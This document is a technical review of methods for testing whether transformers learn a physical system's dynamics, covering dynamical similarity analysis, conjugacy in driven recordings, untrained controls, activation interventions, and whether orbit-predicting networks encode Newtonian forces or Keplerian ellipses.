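| Driven mode or closed loop | In driven mode, the true measurements also shape the recording |

Delays can hide that a readout is not a state. As shown earlier, a readout containing only the predicted next position p(t) has a closure error of 0.75 at θ = 60°. But the pair p(t), p(t−1) determines the spring's full state and advances exactly, so a Koopman matrix fitted to two delays has the correct eigenvalues. DSA would then find a perfect match with the spring, but this match applies to the stacked readouts and does not mean that the network carries the full state in a single vector.

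Driven recordings cause a different problem. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, point out that DSA may classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs. Their method fits two matrices,

next state = A · state + B · input,

and compares the internal part A and the input part B separately. In a simulation, they observed two of 20 units in networks that shared either their internal dynamics or their response to input. On a measure of how well the distances group networks with the same internal dynamics, where 1 is best, DSA scored 0.60 and the new method 0.94 in one example run.

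This separation may fail for a transformer that predicts a physical system well. Suppose the readout contains x(t) and a perfect prediction p(t). The next input, x(t+1), equals p(t), so it is already part of the state. We then cannot tell from the data how much A and B each contribute to the next readout, because every division fits equally well. Independent noise on the inputs would let us distinguish the two contributions. In driven mode, even a perfect score may be uninformative, as the next section explains.

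A study of recurrent networks illustrates how much the settings matter in practice. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained networks on symbolic descriptions of images, froze their recurrent weights and retrained only the input and output layers on real images. They then used DSA to compare these networks with others trained on images from the start. Their baseline was the distances among the networks trained on images from the start, which differed only in their random seeds.

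The hybrid networks were within this baseline in 8 of 11 settings. They exceeded it when Bai and colleagues used only two principal components, three delays instead of two, or rank two instead of three. Each trial lasted only six frames, which limited how far they could increase the delays or rank. Bai and colleagues caution that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence.

A baseline like this is necessary because a single distance is hard to interpret. A lower DSA score does not imply that two systems are closer to being topologically conjugate, although *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes it that way. The matrices F and G are a counterexample. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, a collection of tests for models of neural activity, notes that users of the angular score typically emphasise relative distances over absolute ones.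 For a transformer, useful comparisons would include retrained copies, an untrained network, and a network trained on a system known to have different dynamics.

No published study seems to have applied DSA or CSA to a transformer's activations over physical time. Ostrow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that DSA could be applied to generative transformers, but they tested it only on other kinds of network. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs (2024)* extended DSA to Mamba, a recurrent state-space model. Bai and colleagues trained transformers but compared them only by their answers.

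In the closest work on transformers, Redman and colleagues compared Koopman eigenvalues for networks that do and do not undergo grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training data to generalising. They found that the two groups had non-conjugate dynamics. However, they treated the network's weights as the state and the course of training as time, so the result does not concern how a trained transformer advances a physical state.

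## Why recordings on true trajectories match the true dynamics automatically

When a transformer runs on true measurements, the dynamics of its activations will probably match those of the physical system. This is weak evidence of learning, because the activations of a network with random weights would usually match too, and so would the raw measurements.

### From physical state to activation

We consider a physical system with an invertible update map f and fixed constants, and a transformer that reads the last n measurements in driven mode.

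1. The current state s determines all earlier states, because f is invertible. It therefore determines the whole window, Ψ(s) = (m(s), m(f⁻¹(s)), …).
2. The window determines every activation. If N is the function from windows to the recorded activations, then a = A(s), where A = N ∘ Ψ.
3. Suppose A is continuous and one-to-one on a compact (closed and bounded) set K of states that f maps onto itself, such as all states of the spring up to some amplitude. A continuous one-to-one map on a compact set has a continuous inverse, so A is a valid change of coordinates.
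4. Define g = A ∘ f ∘ A⁻¹ on the recorded activations. Then A(f(s)) = g(A(s)), which is the definition of conjugacy.

The weights matter only in step 3, where A must be one-to-one. The prediction error does not matter, so a network that always outputs 7 could pass. If N leaves the window unchanged, the argument applies to the raw measurements. A low closure error can be trivial on clean recordings because g gives the next activation exactly.

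The network does not compute g. The physical system produces the next measurement, and the network only translates each new window into activations.

All this follows from the definitions, and the main step is already published. *Interpretable Design of Reservoir Computing Networks using Realization Theory* (Miao, Narayanan and Li, 2021) gives the map Ψ ∘ f ∘ Ψ⁻¹ for delay vectors and describes it as the same dynamical system after a change of coordinates. Activations are in turn a function of the delay vector.

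A is one-to-one more often than one might expect. For networks that read tokens, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts produce different final vectors with probability one, even at random initial weights. It also found no two prompts with the same final vector in billions of comparisons across six language models. Physical states that fall into the same bins get the same tokens, so these activations can be one-to-one only with the token windows. For real-valued measurements there is no equally general theorem, but a vector with hundreds of dimensions has ample room for a state of two or four numbers.

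### Two delays and arbitrary weights

For the spring, the window w = (x(t), x(t−1)) is a matrix M times the state (x, v/ω), with

M = (1, 0; cos(θ), −sin(θ)).

The window after w is Cw, where C = (2cos(θ), −1; 1, 0) is the recurrence in matrix form. Multiplying out gives MR = CM, where R is the matrix that advances the state by one step. M is invertible unless sin(θ) = 0, so outside that case the dynamics of the raw windows are conjugate to those of the spring.

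Now add a layer with weights picked arbitrarily, W = (2, 1; 1, 3), and record a = Ww. At θ = 60° the activations obey

a(t+1) = WCW⁻¹a(t) = (2.2, −1.4; 2.6, −1.2) a(t).

This matrix has trace 1 and determinant 1, so its eigenvalues are cos(60°) ± i sin(60°), the same as the spring's. Any other invertible W would give the same eigenvalues. Applying tanh to each activation would make the update nonlinear, but tanh is one-to-one, so the update would still be conjugate to the spring's.

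### Untrained reservoirs

Researchers have studied this effect for decades in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights and a trained output layer. When a physical system drives such a network, the network's state r(t) often becomes a fixed function of the physical state s(t), so that r(t) = φ(s(t)). This is called generalized synchronization. *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega, 2021) traces the term to a 1995 paper by Rulkov and colleagues.

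Two units are enough to see it. Let the spring's position drive

r₁(t) = 0.5r₁(t−1) + x(t) and r₂(t) = −0.5r₂(t−1) + x(t).

Without input, both units decay to zero. With a spring at θ = 60° as input, they settle into

r₁ = x − 0.577v/ω and r₂ = 0.714x + 0.247v/ω.

These two numbers determine the spring's state, so the recorded pair evolves with the spring's eigenvalues. The network's own eigenvalues, 0.5 and −0.5, disappear from the recording once the effect of the starting values has faded. *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling brain recordings, addresses a similar confusion. In its simulations, models that ignored the measured input recovered a network's intrinsic eigenvalues less accurately.

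For a linear reservoir r(t) = Br(t−1) + c·m(s(t)), the synchronized state is a weighted sum over the past:

φ(s) = Σ Bʲ c m(f⁻ʲ(s)), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

If B shifts each entry down by one place, φ(s) is the delay vector, so Takens' theorem is a special case. Grigoryeva and colleagues prove that, for a system of dimension q, a random linear reservoir with at least 2q+1 units almost surely gives an embedding if the measurement is generic and past inputs fade from the reservoir quickly enough. The recorded reservoir is then conjugate to the physical system. *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2025) extends this to generic nonlinear reservoirs that synchronize.

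Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, prove a related result for continuous-time networks. They require that two copies of the network with the same input converge, and that the measurement and its first ℓ time derivatives determine the physical state. The network needs at least ℓ+1 units per measured quantity, which is two for the spring. If the network also satisfies a rank condition, as almost all do, and runs fast enough, the map from physical to network states is one-to-one. Their claim that earlier reservoir work had no such guarantee is too strong, because the two theorems above provide one for generic networks, though not for any particular network.

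One way to check the convergence requirement, described in *Using Echo-State Networks to Reproduce Rare Events in Chaotic Systems* (2025), is to start two copies of a reservoir in different states and feed them the same input. If they end up in the same state, the input alone determines that state. A transformer that recomputes its window passes automatically after n measurements, because it has no memory outside that window.

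### Hidden variables before and after training

Being one-to-one is all or nothing, but a reconstruction can be better or worse, and training can improve it. Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete measured this improvement in the experiment where state-space models had a head start over transformers. The state-space models were linear recurrent units, and both kinds of network had to predict the x coordinate of the Lorenz system. Every 50 passes through the data, the researchers applied three kinds of test to the layer's output:

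- how accurately a linear or nonlinear decoder could recover the two unmeasured coordinates
- how many of a point's 20 nearest neighbours were also its neighbours in the true state space
- how much the future varied among points that were close together in the network

Both kinds of network improved during training, and the transformers gradually approached the recurrent units. The recurrent units predicted slightly better, but added noise increased their error by a larger percentage.

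Prediction quality correlated with nonlinear decoding (0.76), neighbour overlap (0.64) and linear decoding (0.56). These correlations pool both architectures, and the recurrent units did better on both prediction and these measures, so the correlations may partly reflect the difference between architectures. Ostrow and colleagues note that DSA tests for exactly the relation between a system and its delay embedding, but they did not apply it here.

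The reservoir theorems would lead us to expect the recurrent units' head start. The transformers' poor start is consistent with the derivation, because a one-to-one map can still place different states so close together that noise hides the difference. The change during training is therefore more informative than the final score.

### Where the argument fails

The derivation holds only if the current state determines the whole input. With measurement noise, the same state can produce many different windows. With a growing context, the same state can also occur with different inputs, because the record is longer when the spring returns to an earlier state. The physical state may still be a function of the activations, at least approximately, which would make the physical dynamics a factor of the recorded dynamics.

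The activations can also give different states the same representation. In the earlier readout that averages five positions, the average is always zero at θ = 72°, so the velocity is lost. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can lose more information. If a linear embedding turns the position x into x times a fixed vector, normalizing the result leaves only the sign of x. Layers that receive only these normalized vectors cannot distinguish a large oscillation from a small one. Adding a constant vector to the embedding avoids this problem.

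Finally, the derivation fails in closed loop, where the motion depends on the weights and a match is no longer automatic.

### Untrained controls

The simplest safeguard is to repeat every measurement on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw window. Only the difference between the trained network's scores and these baseline scores can be evidence of learning.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) trained transformers on Rayworld, a simulated world in which two discs move at constant velocity and the network sees only a one-dimensional image of them. A nonlinear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one, with scores within 0.03 of each other (1 is perfect). The gap was larger only in a version where discs vanished for up to 12 frames, so the network had to carry their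 positions forward.

*RigidBench* (2026) reports that probes for physical quantities also score above chance on an untrained video transformer, because the input already has spatial structure. Comparisons between networks also need untrained networks as a control. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), trained and untrained networks of one architecture could be more similar to each other than trained networks of different architectures.

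### Closed-loop runs and kicks

A closed-loop run tests the rule the network has learned. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* trained transformers on the logistic map only at values of r between 2 and 3, where every trajectory settles on a fixed point. In closed loop at higher values of r, the transformers produced cycles whose period doubled seven times, up to 128. The ratio between successive doubling intervals was 4.6687, compared with 4.6691 for the true map. When the training data paired the trajectories with the wrong values of r, the doublings disappeared. A driven recording could not have shown any of this. At r = 3.5, for example, the input repeats every four steps, so the activations of a network that reads a fixed window would also repeat every four steps, whatever its weights.

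A closed loop can also be unstable, as with one of the three-delay predictors discussed earlier. *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (2018) explains that, in a reservoir, the copy of the true motion attracts nearby states only if deviations from it shrink over time.

One can test whether the match between the network's dynamics and the true dynamics is stable by changing a single measurement in the window, so that no true trajectory contains the altered window, and checking whether the network returns to a true motion. This does not test whether the two dynamics are the same, because the physical system has no counterpart to the altered window.

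### Two pasts for one state

If a network has compressed its input into the physical state, it should always make the same predictions from the same state, regardless of what came before. We cannot test this with clean data from an invertible system, because each state has only one past. Two recordings that reach the same state have identical windows, so any deterministic network makes the same predictions for both.

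One way to get a second past is to strike the mass. Take θ = 60° and two recordings with the newest position last:

| History | Last five positions | True next position |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| At rest, then struck | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Both masses end in the same state. The predictor x(t) − x(t−1) correctly gives 0 for both. Now consider

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) − 0.5x(t−2) + 0.5x(t−3).

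This predictor is also exact on every undisturbed recording, but it gives 0.25 for the struck mass. Its prediction still depends on the past after the state is known, and no undisturbed recording could have shown this.

A network may fail this test because it has never seen a struck mass. If it trained on springs of many frequencies, it may also mistake the strike for a change in frequency. A fair version of the test would include occasional strikes in the training data.

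In a non-invertible system, two different pasts can lead to the same state without any intervention. In the logistic map with r = 2.5, both 0.2 and 0.8 lead to 0.4, and the next value is 0.6 either way. A network that takes two or more past values as input should therefore predict 0.6 for both histories.

### Different routes to the same intersection

Discrete worlds often have many paths to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) uses this to test models of worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. The tests build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that in the smallest description of such a world, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other.

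The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid from one state but not the other. These continuations may need to be long. For example, in one game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states but fails the distinction test completely.

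Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes like those in Teoh and colleagues' experiment, where the state is the current intersection and the destination. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks.

| Model | Legal next turn | Linear probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
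|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest paths usually make different predictions after two routes to the same place, even though the probe would suggest that all three trained models represent the taxi's location. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but about half the time it also distinguishes histories that lead to the same state, so its predictions depend on something in the past besides the state.

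These failures have practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, only 8% of the shortest-path model's routes stayed valid, compared with nearly all of the random-walk model's. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games failed the compression test and performed poorly after forced moves, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both.

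The tests do not transfer directly to a spring, because they require finitely many states and a clear distinction between legal and illegal moves. For continuous measurements, one would instead compare predicted trajectories and decide how large a difference counts as a failure.

### Replacing the activations

The tests so far treat the network as a whole. To find out whether particular activations encode the state, researchers change them and see whether the predictions change accordingly.

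The crudest intervention removes information. *RigidBench* removed the directions associated with an object's position in the video model Wan, which raised the model's error far more than removing random directions or directions with similar variance. This shows that the directions matter, but not that they hold a state.

Swapping activations is more specific. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* kept the past values fixed and replaced one layer's attention output with the output computed for a different r. In one transformer, a swap in the second layer moved the prediction almost all the way to what the model would predict for the new r, while a swap in the first layer had practically no effect. So in this network the second layer's attention supplies r, which is part of the full state when it varies between recordings.

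Brodjian and colleagues tested the whole state by changing it in a simulator, for example by moving a disc, and editing the transformer's activations to match. They then compared the transformer's prediction with the simulator's next output. They edited the activations either along directions found by probes or by replacing a layer's entire vector with the output of a separate map from simulator states to activations. The scores run from −1 (the prediction matches the unedited world) to +1 (it matches the edited one).

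| World | Linear probe accuracy (1 is perfect) | Edit along linear probe | Edit along nonlinear probe | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

In the second row, pieces never change colour and every game fills the board in the same pattern, so a piece's colour depends only on its square. Probes read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but no edit works because the network never needs to represent colour separately.

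In Rayworld, full replacement works where edits along the probes fail, but Brodjian and colleagues found that the replacement writes a rough version of the next image into the network rather than a description of the discs. So a correct next prediction is not enough, and the edited network should also get later steps right. The one-layer transformer discussed earlier can fail to do this because later positions never read the replaced vector.

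Brodjian and colleagues also changed the training so that the network had to produce a vector before receiving the viewpoint for the next image. In a version of Rayworld with coarser images, this raised the scores of the two probe-based edits from +0.21 to +0.55 and from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain disappeared when the drawing step could read the whole history, because the vector no longer had to contain everything that step needed. To make an edit last over many generated frames, they rewrote the history itself, as one would expect if the window carries the state from step to step.

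## Orbits with two correct descriptions: forces and ellipses

A planet's motion has two standard descriptions. Kepler described the path as an ellipse, and Newton explained it by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun. Researchers have tried to find out which one a transformer learns from recorded orbits, but the two descriptions may represent the same dynamics.

### Accurate positions and poor forces

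In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts planetary positions has also learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets, ignoring the planets' pull on one another, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. The training set had 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

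The transformer had 109 million parameters and predicted held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a new task. The task was to output the gravitational force on a planet, whose size is

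F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as training data. The network's force arrows at the other points were poor.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on force magnitudes from about 9,000 two-body systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to express its outputs on other systems in terms of m₁, m₂ and r. Five samples of 1,000 outputs, which they call galaxies, gave five different formulas. In one the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and in another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). With a nearest-neighbour model that received the true state, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

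Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample. According to their appendix, however, all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If that function had followed Newton's law closely, the five searches would probably have found the law, as they did for the nearest-neighbour model. But a formula search returns a formula even when no short one fits, so the five formulas may be five poor fits to the same function.

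### The state that the force tests assume

The paper's main test, the inductive bias probe, is more general. It fine-tunes the network on many small invented tasks in which the correct output depends only on the state, then checks whether the network's answers to new inputs also depend only on the state. For a planet and its sun, Vafa and colleagues take the state to be six numbers, two each for relative position, relative velocity and the masses. They created 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and the output in each task was a weighted sum of these numbers. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

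The paper also applies the probe to board games and other worlds with finitely many states. There the probe depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state, so relabelling the states makes no difference, as the paper points out. The orbital version loses this advantage because "similar" now means close in position, velocity and mass. Two points on opposite sides of the same ellipse are far apart in position and velocity, but if they are described by the ellipse and the planet's progress along it, only one number differs. A network that encoded the ellipse and the progress perfectly might generalise smoothly in those terms and still do badly on this test.

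Another difficulty is that the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which cannot be inferred from its positions in the main data set. The sun there is at least 500 times heavier than any planet, so a planet's own mass hardly affects its path. Similarly, a spring's mass and stiffness cannot be inferred separately from its positions. The nearest-neighbour model received the masses, but the transformer did not.

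Vafa and colleagues reduced this handicap by rescaling the force arrows so that the largest in each orbit had length one and, in the magnitude task, by supplying two true forces from every test orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, recorded relative to their common centre of mass. The two bodies' distances from that centre give the ratio of the masses, and the orbital period gives their sum, so the positions determine both masses. The force predictions were still poor, and the fitted law was m₁/exp(r), so missing masses cannot explain the whole failure.

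Later results from Christou and colleagues suggest caution with scores for force direction. When they doubled the star's mass without retraining, their best model's average cosine between predicted and true directions fell from 0.54 to 0.41. The true direction at a given position does not depend on the star's mass, so a network that computed it from position should have lost little. They also examined one orbit for which they had trained models on force labels from the start. Replacing each model's predictions with their average, a single constant arrow, raised the score from 0.373 to 0.388. They picked this orbit after looking at the results, but it shows that a model can get a positive score without predicting a force that turns with the planet.

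### Forces from short windows, ellipses from long ones

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for the poor force predictions, starting with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. A linear probe fitted to the trained vectors in Vafa and colleagues' network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network without a good map of space will have difficulty computing distances and therefore forces, although the network might have such a map in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

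More data improve the map, and more bins make it worse. In small transformers trained on sine waves, which are recordings of a frictionless spring, the probe's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

The researchers avoided the problem by training new transformers on real-valued coordinates, with the noisy contexts described earlier to keep the closed loop stable. Each recording contained a planet's positions at 100 times, 0.2 time units apart, as it orbited a fixed sun with GM = 1 (M is the sun's mass). The orbits varied in size, elongation and orientation. They trained networks with different context lengths, fitted linear probes to activations throughout each network and reported the best R² for each quantity.

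| Context length | Force (size and both components) | Ellipse (both semi-axes and the direction and degree of elongation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The difference is larger than it looks, because the unexplained variance rises from 0.1% or 0.2% to about 10%. Between the two extremes, the results shifted gradually from the force towards the ellipse as the context grew longer. (One caption in the appendix states the opposite, but the main text and the other results clearly support this trend.) *Drawing Auxiliary Lines* (Yang, 2026), a personal project, repeated the probes at context length 100 and also found lower scores for force, on average 0.273 below those for the ellipse.

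Liu and colleagues conclude that the two networks learned different world models. In their account, the short-context network is Newtonian, computing the force and taking a step, while the long-context network is Keplerian, fitting an ellipse to all the positions and continuing the curve.

### One state space, two coordinate systems

For a planet around a fixed sun of known mass, position and velocity together make up the state, which has four numbers. An ellipse with a planet on it also takes four numbers:

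- the semi-major axis a, which is half the ellipse's longest diameter
- the eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets thinner
- the orientation, which is the direction from the sun to the perihelion, the orbit's closest point
- the phase, which is 0 at the perihelion and grows at a constant rate to 2π over one revolution

We can convert position r = (x, y) and velocity v = (v₁, v₂) into these numbers. With GM = 1, the energy per unit of mass gives the semi-major axis:

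energy = |v|²/2 − 1/|r|, a = −1/(2 · energy).

The angular momentum per unit of mass is L = xv₂ − yv₁, and the vector

A = (v₂L − x/|r|, −v₁L − y/|r|)

points towards the perihelion and has length e. This is the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which Liu and colleagues used as a probe target for the ellipse's elongation.

Suppose the planet is at r = (0.5, 0) with v = (0, 1.732). Its energy is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so a = 1. Its angular momentum is 0.866, so A = (0.5, 0) and e = 0.5. The planet is at perihelion, and its phase is 0.

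The phase grows at the rate a^(−3/2), which is 1 here, so each step of 0.2 time units adds 0.2 radians. To turn the phase back into a position, we solve Kepler's equation,

phase = E − e sin(E),

for the auxiliary angle E. With the perihelion on the positive x axis, the position is then (a(cos(E) − e), a√(1−e²) sin(E)). For a phase of 0.2, E is 0.390 and the position is (0.425, 0.329).

| Step | Position | Velocity | a | e | Orientation | Phase |
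|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.732) | 1 | 0.5 | 0° | 0.0 |
| 1 | (0.425, 0.329) | (−0.708, 1.490) | 1 | 0.5 | 0° | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.242, 0.581) | (−1.066, 1.021) | 1 | 0.5 | 0° | 0.4 |

Newton's force leads to the same positions. At the start, it accelerates the planet towards the sun at a rate of 4. If we keep this acceleration constant for the whole step, we miss the next position by 0.018. If we take two half-steps and recompute the force in between, we miss it by 0.011, and we can make the error as small as we like by taking shorter steps. Vafa and colleagues generated their training data by solving Kepler's equation. A careful simulation of Newton's force would have produced the same recordings, so the data fit both descriptions equally well.

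The conversion breaks down at circular orbits. A circle has no closest point, so orientation and phase lose their separate meanings, and only their sum, the planet's angle, remains. Two orbits with e = 0.001 and perihelia on opposite sides of the sun almost coincide, yet their orientations differ by 180°. Using a, the vector A and the sum of orientation and phase as coordinates avoids this jump. (We also have to leave out planets that fall straight into the sun and treat clockwise and anticlockwise orbits separately.)

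In these coordinates, the conversion h is smooth and has a smooth inverse. If f advances position and velocity by one step under Newton's force, and g keeps the ellipse and advances the phase, then h(f(s)) = g(h(s)). The two descriptions are therefore conjugate, even under the strictest version of the definition, so a conjugacy test on single-planet data cannot distinguish a Newtonian network from a Keplerian one, however accurate the test is.

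The test cannot even distinguish gravity from a spring if the data come from a single orbit. The planet in the example advances by the same phase in every step, so its motion is conjugate to that of a spring with θ = 0.2 radians at a fixed amplitude. Telling the two apart requires orbits of different sizes, because larger orbits have lower frequencies, while a spring's frequency does not depend on its amplitude.

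In closed loop, one transformer has a window of two positions, or four numbers, and the other has a window of 100 positions, or 200 numbers. No continuous invertible map exists between spaces of different dimensions, so the two full window maps cannot be conjugate. This difference comes from the context lengths and would remain if both networks computed forces. If their predictions are exact, both maps are conjugate to the planet's motion on windows from true orbits.

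*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) starts from this kind of ambiguity in a system's hidden parameters, with orbital mechanics as an example. It treats two models that fit the same observations as equivalent up to an invertible change of parameters, and its goal is to recover each parameter only up to reordering and smooth rescaling.

### What a linear probe can tell

Since either set of coordinates determines the other, the probe results describe how each network encodes the state. For circular orbits with radii spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the position determines the force exactly, but the best linear prediction of the force's x component from the position has an R² of only 0.28, because the force shrinks with distance while the coordinates grow. A linear probe for this component would therefore score 0.28 on a network that stored only the position and 1 on a network that also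 stored the position divided by |r|³, although both networks would contain the same information.

The quantities that Liu and colleagues probed in the main text are not complete states either. With GM fixed, the force depends only on the current position, not on velocity. The network receives that position as an input, so it could compute the force without learning anything about motion. The ellipse's two semi-axes and the vector A contain three independent numbers, which identify the ellipse but not the planet's position on it. These numbers stay constant along the orbit, so their update rule is exact but trivial, like that of the energy in the three-mass experiment.

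A network labeled as a force model or an ellipse model must represent more than that label suggests if it forecasts well. The appendix lists the direction from the sun to the planet as a target under both headings, because the ellipse model uses it to locate the planet and the force model uses it to set the direction of the force.

Nor is a readable force the whole of the short-context network's rule. The simplest rule that uses two positions and the current force is

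r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) + 0.04 F(t),

where 0.04 is the square of the time step and F(t) is the force per unit of mass. At the perihelion of the example orbit, it misses the next position by 0.010. An accurate network has to correct for the change in force during the step. The two positions contain enough information to do so if the direction of travel is known, because they determine the orbit and therefore all its coordinates, including those of the ellipse.

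The difference in encoding may still reflect a useful difference in computation. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts forecast more accurately, and they attribute this to the ellipse method's robustness to noise. In the example, if each position is off by 0.01, a velocity computed from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.07. At the perihelion, an extra 0.07 of speed raises a from 1 to 1.33 and lowers the phase advance from 0.2 to 0.13 radians per step. With 100 positions, the errors largely average out, and it is natural to average quantities that stay constant along the orbit.

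A result from Christou and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained long-context transformers to output a physical quantity alongside the next position. Over three training runs, predicting angular momentum, which is constant along the orbit, lowered the average forecast error from 1.08 to 0.14 squared astronomical units. Predicting the force raised it to 4.88, but the runs differed so much that the increase may be due to chance. In a follow-up with five runs, predicting angular momentum gave a lower error than the plain model in every run, but it gave a lower error than predicting a control quantity, which varies along the orbit, in only three.

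### Why the distinction might still matter

Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction doesn't show what a network has learned, because a network can forecast by fitting curves to past data, while scientific understanding requires the simple laws that generate the data. They speculate that only a network with such laws can predict situations far outside its training data. In the ICML version of the paper, they call the Newtonian model a "veridical world model."

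In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu writes more cautiously that world models are not unique and that many may perform equally well when a network has only one task. Newton's account is preferable because force laws apply to both planetary and chaotic motion, while fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion.

This is a good reason to care about the distinction, but it concerns what happens when the system changes, whereas the paper's probes use ordinary orbits, on which both descriptions are exact. Tests that confirm a single law have the same limit. *LAWFUL* (2026) tests whether a transformer uses a law that the researchers supply, and finds that a model kept obeying the Doppler relation when they rescaled the speed of recorded movements. *LAWFUL* acknowledges that its method does not address how to choose among candidate laws or levels of description.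 On single-planet orbits, such a test could confirm both Newton's law and Kepler's.

### A kick, a third body and a different force

A local force rule uses the two newest positions and the force, while ellipse continuation fits one ellipse to the entire window. Telling these two accounts apart requires a change that affects their predictions differently.

The easiest change is a kick, like the strike to the spring in the previous section. Suppose a kick slows the example planet at its perihelion from 1.732 to 1.414. Its new orbit is a circle of radius 0.5, and its next two positions are (0.422, 0.268) and (0.213, 0.453). An accurate local rule can predict the second position from the first and the position at the kick, since both lie on the new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions still has 98 from before the kick. If it continues the old ellipse, it predicts (0.242,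 0.581), an error of 0.13. The old positions take another 98 steps to leave the window.

However, a network could pass by computing a new ellipse from the two most recent positions. A kick therefore shows how much of the past a network uses, but not whether it uses forces or ellipses. The kicks must also vary independently of the planet's state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that learning how a system responds to actions depends on how much the actions still vary once the state is known. If every planet received the same kick at its perihelion, a network could learn the kicked path as another kind of orbit.

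A third body adds a pull, so the path is no longer exactly an ellipse. Newton's account needs only one more force of the same form. In the ellipse account, a, e and the orientation change over time in a way that depends on the third body's position. If the network does not receive that position, even a local rule makes errors. These errors stay small in driven mode because the newest positions already reflect most of the disturbance, and the rule misses only the extra pull during one step. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions, by contrast, is fitted to a path that the third body has disturbed for 20 time units.

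The disturbance must be large enough for the network to detect. According to *Keplerian Motion vs. N-body*, a page in the documentation for the orbit-computing software jorbit, Jupiter pulls main-belt asteroids about an arcsecond off their ellipses within a few weeks. At a distance of two astronomical units (AU), an arcsecond is about 0.00001 AU, while each bin in Vafa and colleagues' data is 0.014 AU wide.

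Adding planets does not help distinguish a force rule from an ellipse rule if the planets do not attract one another. Christou and colleagues took transformers trained on one-planet systems and tested them on four-planet systems, but each planet still followed its own ellipse, so an ellipse rule would have remained exact. All four models they compared did worse than assuming that the planets do not move. This failure shows that the models could not handle the longer list of bodies, but it does not show whether they had learned forces or ellipses.

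The third possibility is a force that depends differently on distance. Doubling gravity at every distance would change the periods, but the orbits would still be ellipses. By a theorem of Joseph Bertrand, the inverse-square force and the spring force are the only central forces under which every bounded orbit closes. (A spring in two dimensions also produces ellipses, but with the attracting point at the centre.) If we add a pull of 0.01/r³ to the example, the perihelion moves forward by about 2.4° per revolution. This gives the motion a second frequency, so even a conjugacy test could in principle detect the change.

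A network trained only on inverse-square orbits would get this motion wrong whether it uses forces or ellipses, because its training data has no examples of the new force. A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same small amount of new data and measure how quickly they adapt. A network that uses the local force rule only has to relearn how force depends on distance, while one that uses ellipses has to learn a new family of curves.

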